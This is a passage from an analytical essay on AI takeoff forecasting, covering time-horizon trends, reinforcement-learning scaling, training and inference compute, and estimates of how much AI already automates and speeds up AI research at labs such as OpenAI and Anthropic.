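The larger risk is in the range of task lengths that agents have yet to reach. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take about 30 hours, and 2,000 hours is another six doublings, more than half the distance in the example. The November 2026 suite has longer tasks, but METR estimated how long they would take people. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. AC would come sooner if there were another flat stretch, and later if there were a steep one.

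A flat or steep stretch in the relationship between human time and difficulty would also look like a change in the speed of AI progress. If ability improved at a constant rate and difficulty leveled off for tasks that take humans more than 100 hours, the measured horizon would suddenly grow faster than exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress counts as exponential depends on the measure. The doubling difficulty growth factor therefore reflects both how fast AI improves and how human time relates to difficulty, and horizon data alone can't separate them. Kwa left time horizons out of his own model, and he expects that even rough estimates of more direct measures, such as uplift, would narrow the range of dates much further.

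## Adapting the models to reasoning and reinforcement learning

In late 2024, AI companies began using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason at length before answering. A model attempts many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first well-known models trained this way.

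A model's capability now depends on the compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for inference, which includes the reasoning a model does while answering. The older takeoff models use a single number for training compute. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, given two to five years to experiment with that much compute. The calculation doesn't include how a lab divides that amount between stages of training.

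### Equal compute, unequal capability

Suppose several models each take 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that ten times as much pretraining adds 10 ECI points while ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 5. The 5 is only an illustration, but the 10 is close to what Ho and colleagues measured for Llama models, which is 8 to 11 points depending on how one converts their units.

| Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Pretraining FLOP | Reinforcement learning FLOP | Points above the first model |
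|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 0 |
| 1% | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5.0 |
| 10% | 9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 9.5 |
| 33% | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10.9 |
| 90% | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 |

Raising reinforcement learning's share of compute from 0.1% to 10% takes little compute from pretraining and adds 9.5 points. At a fixed split, ten times the total compute adds 15 points, so a modeler who looks only at total compute will record the 9.5 points as a 4.3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But a lab can make this change only once. The best possible split adds only 1.3 points more, and beyond it the loss of pretraining outweighs the gain from more reinforcement learning.

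A trained model's capability can also vary considerably with how long its users let it reason. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the improvement was about as large as letting o1 use three times as many tokens per answer. At that rate, using ten times as many tokens per answer is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, or 10 points in the example.

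The single-number approach has some experimental support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon, with about the same slope in both. But labs improved models of this older kind mainly by pretraining larger versions. The test shows only that the approach works when the split hardly changes, and it changed a lot after 2024.

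### Temporary boost or lasting change

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of the best models over time and estimated the meeting point from the data. The lines met in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. On simulated data with constant growth, however, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR also found shorter doubling times from 2024 on, which makes a false alarm less likely here, although the two measures draw on many of the same models.

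The estimated date of the acceleration is months before o1 came out, so either something other than reasoning models began the acceleration or the estimate is a little early.

One possible explanation is that the faster growth was a temporary gain from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base. If GPT-5 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3, as its test results suggest, labs increased that compute about a hundredfold in roughly a year. They could not have scaled pretraining that fast because it already took most of their training compute. By mid-2025, xAI had probably used nearly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From that point on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

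80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with a podcast on AI, described why many people expected slower progress in 2026. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, and there weren't enough chips to lengthen it by the same factor again. Reinforcement learning also uses compute very inefficiently, because a model may write hundreds of pages and be trained only on whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining.

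Results from 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. In August 2025, Greenblatt recalled decent arguments for expecting much more reinforcement learning to raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He saw no very large jumps and thought the data were consistent with a single bump when o3 came out.

Even a temporary boost moves the forecast permanently. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven months. In those two years it doubles 6.9 times instead of 3.4, so it ends up 11 times as long as it would have been, and every later milestone on the trend arrives two years sooner. But a modeler should not project the faster rate forward.

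Alternatively, the change may last. Labs have repeatedly scaled up one method until its returns fell and then found another, as 80,000 Hours also pointed out, and reinforcement learning may be the latest of these methods. Or AI may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case growth should keep getting faster.

These explanations led to different predictions for 2026. If the boost was temporary, growth should have fallen toward its earlier rate during 2026 or 2027. If labs had found a lasting source of progress, growth should have stayed at the new rate. If AI was speeding up research, growth should have risen further.

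### Why 2026 did not slow down

Growth did not fall. In April the AI Futures Project reported that new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. In August it estimated that the ECI was growing by 15 points a year, and METR's November results still showed the time horizon doubling in under four months.

Greenblatt had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. Early in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicted that it would instead be a good deal faster. Several models had beaten his expectations, and he now anticipated a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining.

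That last reason affects how to interpret the year, because larger pretraining runs could hide the end of the boost from reinforcement learning, as the values from the earlier example show. For the years after GPT-4, the table uses pretraining growth of 1.6x a year, the upper limit for most leading models in that period.

| Yearly growth in pretraining | Yearly growth in reinforcement learning | ECI points gained a year |
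|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 100x | 12.0 |
| 1.6x | 1.6x | 3.1 |
| 5x | 5x | 10.5 |

These totals leave out better algorithms and longer thinking. If pretraining had kept growing slowly after reinforcement learning caught up with it, growth from training compute would have fallen by three quarters. With both growing 5x a year, that growth falls by only an eighth, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

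The prediction of a slowdown in 2026 was wrong, but the explanation behind it may be partly right. A modeler can't tell from overall capability scores whether one temporary source of growth replaced another. The best evidence for self-acceleration is METR's estimate, cited by Lifland and colleagues in November, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

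Which skills improve may be more informative than the average improvement across skills. Redwood Research estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes, so extra inference compute helps a lot. Judgment and research taste improved much more slowly. Greenblatt suspects that they depend mostly on pretraining, or on reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

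If he is right, a single capability number can't show the difference between reinforcement learning on programming, which could bring AC closer without improving research taste much, and a large pretraining run, which could improve both programming and research taste.

### Putting capability on the ECI scale

Instead of giving each kind of compute its own equation, the AI Futures Project relies on the ECI's straight-line relationship with the logarithm of effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, fix the line with the frontier's score in August 2026 and its yearly growth:

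ECI = 161 + (15 ÷ g) × log₁₀(E ÷ E₀)

Here E is effective compute, E₀ is its value in August 2026, and g is its growth rate at that time in orders of magnitude a year. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 6x, effective compute grows 30x, so g is 1.48 and each order of magnitude adds about 10 points. Training compute then accounts for 7.1 of the 15 points a year and algorithmic efficiency for the other 7.9.

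The conversion lets a modeler use benchmark results for a model whose training compute is unknown, but it doesn't separate the three kinds of compute. Anything that raises scores without raising training compute counts as software progress, including longer thinking and a better split of compute between training stages.

That is harmless as a description of the past but risky in a forecast, which assumes that software will keep contributing its 7.9 points. At 15 points a year, a milestone 30 points away would arrive in 2.0 years. It would take 3.9 years if growth returned immediately to its rate before April 2024, about 7.7 points a year, and 2.9 years if growth slowed to that rate after one more year at 15 points. A modeler can run all three cases and weight them, which is more honest than choosing the trend's start date to get a preferred answer.

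### Simulating the training run

Earlier models also let better algorithms improve AI as soon as researchers found them. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* states that labs can apply improved algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs. This approximation is reasonable when progress takes years, but not when the model predicts a takeoff of a few months, because a large training run can take that long by itself.

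Suppose a takeoff needs four new generations of AI, and each halves the research time for the next. The lab finishes its research, trains the new model for three months, and only then starts on the next generation.

| Research time for each generation | Total without training | Total with training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | 11 months | 23 months | 107% |
| 36, 18, 9 and 4.5 months | 68 months | 80 months | 18% |

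The 12-month delay doubles the length of the fast takeoff but barely changes the slow one. Real delays would be shorter, since researchers keep working while a model trains. The AI Futures Project's simulated training run has the same kind of effect, and it also lets the group estimate what would happen if a government restricted compute for AI development.

A lab in a hurry could train for less time. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run, which would lower the model's score by about 5 ECI points, or four months of progress at the present rate. That loss is large today, but it would matter less in the middle of a takeoff, when better algorithms might make up for it in weeks. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) concludes that a takeoff driven by software alone is much more likely to finish within ten months if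 labs have already cut their largest training runs to a month or less by the time AI research is fully automated.

Reinforcement learning makes the delay even less certain, because a lab can apply it to a model it has already pretrained. Forethought left improvements after pretraining out of its calculation but noted that they might permit a very fast takeoff. A simulation that makes every improvement wait for a full training run will therefore underestimate the speed of takeoff, by an amount that depends on how much labs can still gain from an existing base model.

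Halstead took the late discovery of this bottleneck as a warning that the model might be missing others. In a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations, he therefore requires the period from AC to TED-AI to last at least six months.

### Counting AI workers

Inference compute used to matter little in takeoff models. With Davidson's default settings, training human-level AI took about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a working year, so a lab that had enough compute for the training could run as many copies as it wanted. That assumption is less safe for models that reason for a long time.

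AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicts that the leading company in 2027 will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AIs that do research, 35% for experiments and 20% to generate training data. If a lab had OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and devoted 6% of it to AI researchers, they would have about 104,000 H100-equivalents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process it. At a tenth of its peak speed, each H100-equivalent would produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model working at 50 tokens a second. The lab could therefore run about a million copies.

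If the same work takes ten times as many tokens because the model reasons for longer, the chips do the work of only 100,000 copies. Better inference efficiency or a larger share of compute for inference could restore the number, but a larger share would leave less compute for experiments or training.

A modeler can easily count the same inference compute twice, by taking an AI's ability from a benchmark on which it thought for hours and then calculating the number of AI workers as if it answered at once. According to 80,000 Hours, some agents in METR's tests may have cost as much per hour as a human software engineer. The definition of AC limits the AI to 5% of a project's compute, so a high score that took a lot of compute doesn't show that a system qualifies. *GATE* is better suited to this problem in one respect, because its training and inference draw on the same supply of chips.

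### Data and training environments

None of these changes adds a separate equation for training data. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would probably lengthen his timelines a bit, mainly in cases where labs can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

Reinforcement learning needs data in the form of environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and a way to score the results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He sees this as a sign that human-like AI isn't close, because a system that could learn on the job wouldn't need so much preparation.

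Environments could still be an input to progress even if that conclusion is wrong. AI might automate research without learning every office skill, as long as labs can build environments for the skills research requires. But if each new skill needs its own environments, progress depends on how quickly someone can make them, and extra chips won't help much.

In a takeoff, AIs might build the environments. Greenblatt was unsure how well they could do this, because it is hard to check an environment's quality and nobody knows how much harm many flawed ones would do. He also notes that labs generally can't afford to train on tasks that use as many resources as the largest real projects, so models must learn from smaller tasks and generalize to larger ones. If AIs can build good environments and models generalize in this way, progress on data will speed up along with progress on algorithms, as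 the AI Futures Model assumes. If they can't, people will have to keep supplying environments at a human pace, and the AI Futures Model will predict too fast a takeoff.

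## Estimating how much work AI already does

Some takeoff models need a starting value for the share of work that AI can automate. Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, so anyone running his model has to decide whether AI has passed that point and, if not, how far away it is. Crox's starting value for AI research tasks was 2.5% in late 2024.

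Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counts a task as readily automatable if companies could profitably hand it to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganization. No official statistic measures the share of tasks that meet this standard. Statistical offices count workers, hours and wages by occupation, but nobody records whether a person or an AI did each task. Even complete records would miss the tasks that companies could automate but haven't. Weighting tasks by current prices would also hide some automation. If AI makes translation almost free, translation shrinks as a share of spending, no matter how much of it AI does.

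The available task lists are also too coarse. Economists usually use O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the entry closest to an AI lab's researchers begins with analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. That covers nearly everything such a researcher does, so AI can do some of it, but nobody can say what fraction.

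### Five measures, one occupation

People who write about automation use at least five measures, and often quote one as if it were another:

- the share of tasks that AI could affect
- the share of tasks for which people use AI
- the share of tasks that AI completes unaided
- the share of working time that AI saves
- the share of tasks that AI completes unaided, weighted by wages

A bid analyst, an occupation invented for this example, helps a construction company decide which contracts to compete for. Junior staff do the cheaper parts of the job and senior staff do the expensive parts.

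| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | AI could help | Staff use AI | AI succeeds unaided | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | 10 | $30 | yes | yes | 80% | 3 |
| Draft the bid | 10 | $30 | yes | yes | 40% | 2 |
| Check the figures | 4 | $50 | yes | no | 60% | 0 |
| Decide the price | 8 | $100 | yes | yes | 0% | 1 |
| Meet clients | 8 | $100 | no | no | 0% | 0 |

AI could affect four of the five tasks, or 80%, and staff use it for three, or 60%. Across the five tasks, it completes an average of 36% of the work unaided. It saves only 6 hours out of 40, or 15%, because staff still have to write instructions, check the results and redo the failures, and because nobody has tried it on the figures. The work it can complete unaided accounts for $480 of the $2,400 in weekly wages, or 20%, because it can't do the higher-paid work.

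The wage-weighted share is closest to Davidson's definition, since it counts what AI could do and gives valuable tasks more weight. Choosing the wrong measure can move a forecast by years. Crox used a gap of four orders of magnitude of effective compute between 20% and 100% automation. If each order of magnitude in that gap multiplies the share by the same factor, full automation is 4.0 orders of magnitude away from a starting share of 20%, but only 1.3 away from 60%. If effective compute also grows tenfold a year, using the share of tasks for which people use AI, and so starting at 60% instead of 20%, makes the forecast date for full automation 2.7 years earlier.

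### Evidence from the wider economy

The best-known estimate of the tasks AI could affect is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which rated O\*NET tasks by whether a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time they take. It estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks in this group and about 19% had at least half. Halving the time a task takes is much less than automating it, so these figures are only a loose upper limit on what AI could automate at the time.

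The largest public source on actual use is Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks. In the first edition, people used Claude to assist them in 57% of cases and had it perform the task directly in 43%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The fourth edition, published in January 2026, drew on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from business customers' software, all from November 2025. On Claude.ai, the share of assistance had fallen to 52% and the share of tasks performed directly had risen to 45%.

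The 45% is a share of conversations with Claude. It excludes work done without Claude, so it is not the share of all work that AI has automated. If people used AI for a tenth of their work and handed over 45% of that, they would be handing over 4.5% of their work, including the tasks at which AI failed.

Usage has grown quickly since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzes logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That share doesn't measure whether the agent succeeded, though, and it counts a user who made one such request in a month the same as a user who made fifty. People also use agents for work outside their own occupation. OpenAI found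 that over a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. A fixed list of tasks for each job would misclassify or miss that work.

Tests on paid work come closer to measuring what AI completes unaided. Two that appeared within weeks of each other in the fall of 2025 had very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI took tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at least as good in 48% of comparisons, and by December OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, floor plans and games. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, which made up a little over 1% of the total clients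 had paid.

Both results predate a year of fast progress, so neither describes the AI of late 2026. They differ mostly because the two tests use different kinds of tasks. A GDPval task comes with instructions and background files and usually ends in a document or spreadsheet. A freelance project can need many files in unusual formats that all have to work together. Most jobs contain some work of both kinds. GDPval also overstates how much a company could delegate, because if an AI matches the professional only half the time, someone still has to check its work to find out which half is good enough.

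Unreliability also lowers estimates of economic impact. Anthropic estimated from the speedup on individual tasks that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The estimate fell to 1.2 points when adjusted for success rates on Claude.ai, and to 1.0 when adjusted for those of business customers' software.

Surveys of time saved give much smaller numbers. In November 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a representative sample of US workers about generative AI, and users said it saved them 5.4% of their work hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The figure is old and depends on how many people had adopted AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI could do if companies reorganized around it.

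Time saved is also hard to define. If an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the engineer has saved nine hours only if the dashboard was worth building by hand. For this reason, when METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked about the increase in the value of their work as well as about time. METR also notes that the time a developer takes for each task is less informative when agents run in parallel on several tasks.

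### What the labs report about their own research

AI labs have better records of their own work than statistical offices have of the economy, and in 2026 they began to publish some of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, includes estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

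| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, explains how the company had measured success until then. An AI classifier reviewed agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and had failed, a reported success rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 40%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so modelers shouldn't combine the two reports' figures into one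 series.

In the same report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention, so the share of tasks completed doesn't measure how often agents succeed unaided. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

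Running time is the easiest measure to misread, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Treating agent and human hours as equal would imply that AI did 76% of OpenAI's research and 86% of all work at Anthropic. But Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write.

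Anthropic has also published a graph of how the percentage of its R&D tasks at each of several levels of automation has changed over time. It is one of the measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes for public tracking. Lifland and colleagues extend the graph's trends and project a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. They leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make the date earlier. They also assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If those tasks are harder, the date would be later.

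To get a single share from data of this kind, a modeler has to decide which levels count, and the result depends heavily on that choice. For example, the scale that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026, along with a list of over sixty AI research tasks, runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The percentages below are invented.

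| Level | AI's role | Share of tasks | Share at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works autonomously | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | Completes most of the task under supervision | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | Helps occasionally | 10% | 100% |

The automated share is 5%, 30% or 70%, depending on the lowest level the modeler counts as automated. Averaging the levels and dividing by five gives 59%, but the definitions give no basis for treating a level 3 task as three fifths automated. For Davidson's purposes, the right number is all of level 5 plus the part of level 4 that a company could make autonomous within a year.

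Outsiders can't yet check the labs' figures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its measures from inside the company. But when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### People hand over what they expect AI to manage

OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. They have little reason to delegate tasks they expect the agents to fail, so the rate on all research tasks is almost certainly lower.

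Selection can also distort the trend in either direction. For example, a researcher might have 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones. Agents would succeed on 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so the researcher gives them only the easy ones. Later the agents improve to 90% and 30%, and the researcher gives them every task. Their success rate on assigned tasks then falls from 80% to 48%, even though they improved on both kinds.

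| | Success on tasks handed over | Success on all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 31% |
| After | 48% | 48% |

Measured success falls by 32 points even though the agents got better at both kinds of task. If researchers instead learn which tasks suit agents and stop handing over the rest, measured success rises even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October. Sorting tasks by length reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a three-hour monitoring task is much easier for an agent than a three-hour task on serving code.

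Experiments can have the opposite bias and underestimate how much AI speeds up work. METR found that developers kept some tasks out of its study of AI speedup because they expected AI to help a lot with them and didn't want to risk having to do them without it. METR therefore thinks the speedup could be much higher on the excluded tasks.

The most useful new data would cover all of a lab's tasks, including those that nobody gives to an agent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time among activities. Combining this data with success rates for each activity would allow a direct estimate of the share of work AI already does.

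### Choosing a starting share

Until then, a modeler has to guess what share of the research goes to agents and how well agents would do on the rest. The table applies the 46% success rate to three guesses.

| Share of tasks handed over | Success if agents also got the rest | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 28% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% |

Weighting by value lowers these figures, because researchers still make most of the decisions about what to work on and which results to trust. Including shorter tasks raises them, because agents do better on those. Davidson also allows up to a year to adapt the AI, which raises them further. A reasonable range for AI research in late 2026 is 10% to 40%, with a central value of 20%.

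A defensible estimate of AI's share of cognitive work in the whole economy is 5% to 30%, with a central value of 12%. The low end includes an allowance for how much agents have improved since the Remote Labor Index came out. The high end rests on two unmeasured assumptions, that work like GDPval's makes up about 40% of cognitive work by value and that AI could do three quarters of it. Revenue does little to narrow the range, because generative AI's revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, according to Epoch AI, but it could replace work worth far more than it costs.

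| Starting share | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| Orders of magnitude to full automation | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| AI research | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Orders of magnitude to full automation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

The distances for both kinds of work come from the same curve as before. With tenfold growth a year and no feedback from automation, uncertainty about the starting share alone spreads the date of full automation over about two years.

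A modeler can include this uncertainty in a simulation by drawing a new share for each run from a lognormal distribution, in which a share is as likely to be more than double the central value as less than half of it. If the economy's range is a 90% interval, AI has already passed Davidson's 20% threshold in a little under a fifth of the runs. Each run should calculate the compute requirement from the share it drew, as Crox did. Drawing the share and the requirement separately would produce runs in which AI already does 30% of the work but full automation is as far away as if it did 5%. The draws for the two shares should also be correlated, since an error in judging what agents can do unaided would affect both. The share has to be paired with the effective compute of the models people were using when the data were collected, not with that of a newer model.

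Crox's range for late 2024 was 1% to 10%. At his growth rate of about 12x a year, a starting value of 1% rises to 21% by late 2026, 2.5% rises to 27%, and 10% rises to 40%. All three results are within the new range for AI research, so two more years of data haven't shown which of his starting values was right.

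## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

An AI that does a fifth of a lab's research doesn't make the research a fifth faster. The people it relieves might turn to something more valuable, or they might spend the time waiting for experiments to finish. A takeoff model therefore needs its own estimate of the speedup, and there are three quantities that people call by that name:

- coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises programmers' output
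- labor uplift, the same factor for everything researchers do, including planning experiments and interpreting results
- AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's overall progress

At present, coding uplift is usually the largest of these measures and the speedup in overall progress the smallest. Suppose coding uplift is 4x. If programming used to take half of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with the other half, labor uplift is about 2x. Experiments still need chips, so algorithms improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast. Overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast, because AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute. If a model's input is the overall speedup, a modeler who enters 4x instead of 1.3x will predict a takeoff that starts years too early.

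### Greenblatt's rule

The last two steps of that example use a rule that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The speed of software progress varies as

labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labor and R&D compute doubles the speed of software progress. If R&D compute stays fixed, 4x labor gives 4^0.55, or 2.1x the speed, and reaching 1.7x the speed requires 1.7^(1/0.55), or 2.6x labor. The rule describes the speed at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

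The estimate also covers only software progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so the overall speedup factor is 2/3 × the software speedup factor + 1/3.

| Labor uplift, with R&D compute fixed | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.6x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
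| 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds labor exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with those values, doubling overall progress would take 3.7x or 21x labor instead of 5.3x. He understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8x. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated roughly 40x, ten times the 4x its staff then reported, but Greenblatt doubts that estimate.

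Greenblatt defines labor uplift as serial speedup. A lab has 4x uplift if it would value its AI as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI overestimates the uplift, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI's task-completion data are relevant to the fraction of work that AI does, but that fraction can't easily be converted into any of these measures.

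### Randomized trials

The best way to measure a speedup is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports the result as a 20% slowdown. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made their task times unreliable.

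The refusals probably bias the estimate downward. If half of all developers get a 1.1x speedup and the other half get 2x, and everyone in the second half refuses to take part, the trial measures 1.1x when the average is about 1.5x. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. The follow-up's estimate is therefore roughly a lower bound on the speedup from late-2025 tools, at least for open-source work.

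A later design avoids the refusals, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x over Opus 4.6. The pilot doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The task also has a clear numerical score, and agents do best on tasks of that kind.

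### What staff report

Anthropic has asked its staff about uplift several times. The figures below come from the AI Futures Project, except those for Opus 4.5, which come from wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | power users | median 2x, mean above 3x |
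| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | few details public | geometric mean 4x |

The rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months is hard to interpret because the samples and the statistics both changed. The choice of statistic can matter a lot. In the Opus 4.5 survey, the mean gain over working without AI is twice the median gain.

Greenblatt thought a true 4x very unlikely. His low-confidence guess was 1.55x for all research labor and 1.75x for research engineering. He wrote that if he believed the 4x, his median for the Automated Coder (AC) would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

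METR's survey of technical workers, most of them outside Anthropic, gave lower numbers. Respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 2x in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3x in March 2025. Their median estimate for speed was 3x, but METR expects speedups to overstate the gain in value. The 1.3x estimate contrasts with the slowdown METR measured in its trial at about that time. The two groups did different work, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people overestimate how much AI helps them.

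### Lines of code

Output is harder to misremember than uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before AI tools, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who built the simpler timelines model, worked out what it implies for labor uplift. In the most common economic production function,

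labor uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is √8, or 2.8x, even if AI gives no help with anything else.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other research work. Nobody knows the true degree, but Kwa found that it hardly matters here. If researchers can't make much use of extra code, they move their time to other work. Producing eight times the code in fewer hours then implies a very large speedup per hour, which frees a lot of time. If extra code is very useful, they spend more hours on it, so the speedup per hour must be smaller. These two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or 7.4, and uplift stays between 2.75x and 2.91x over a wide range of degrees of substitution.

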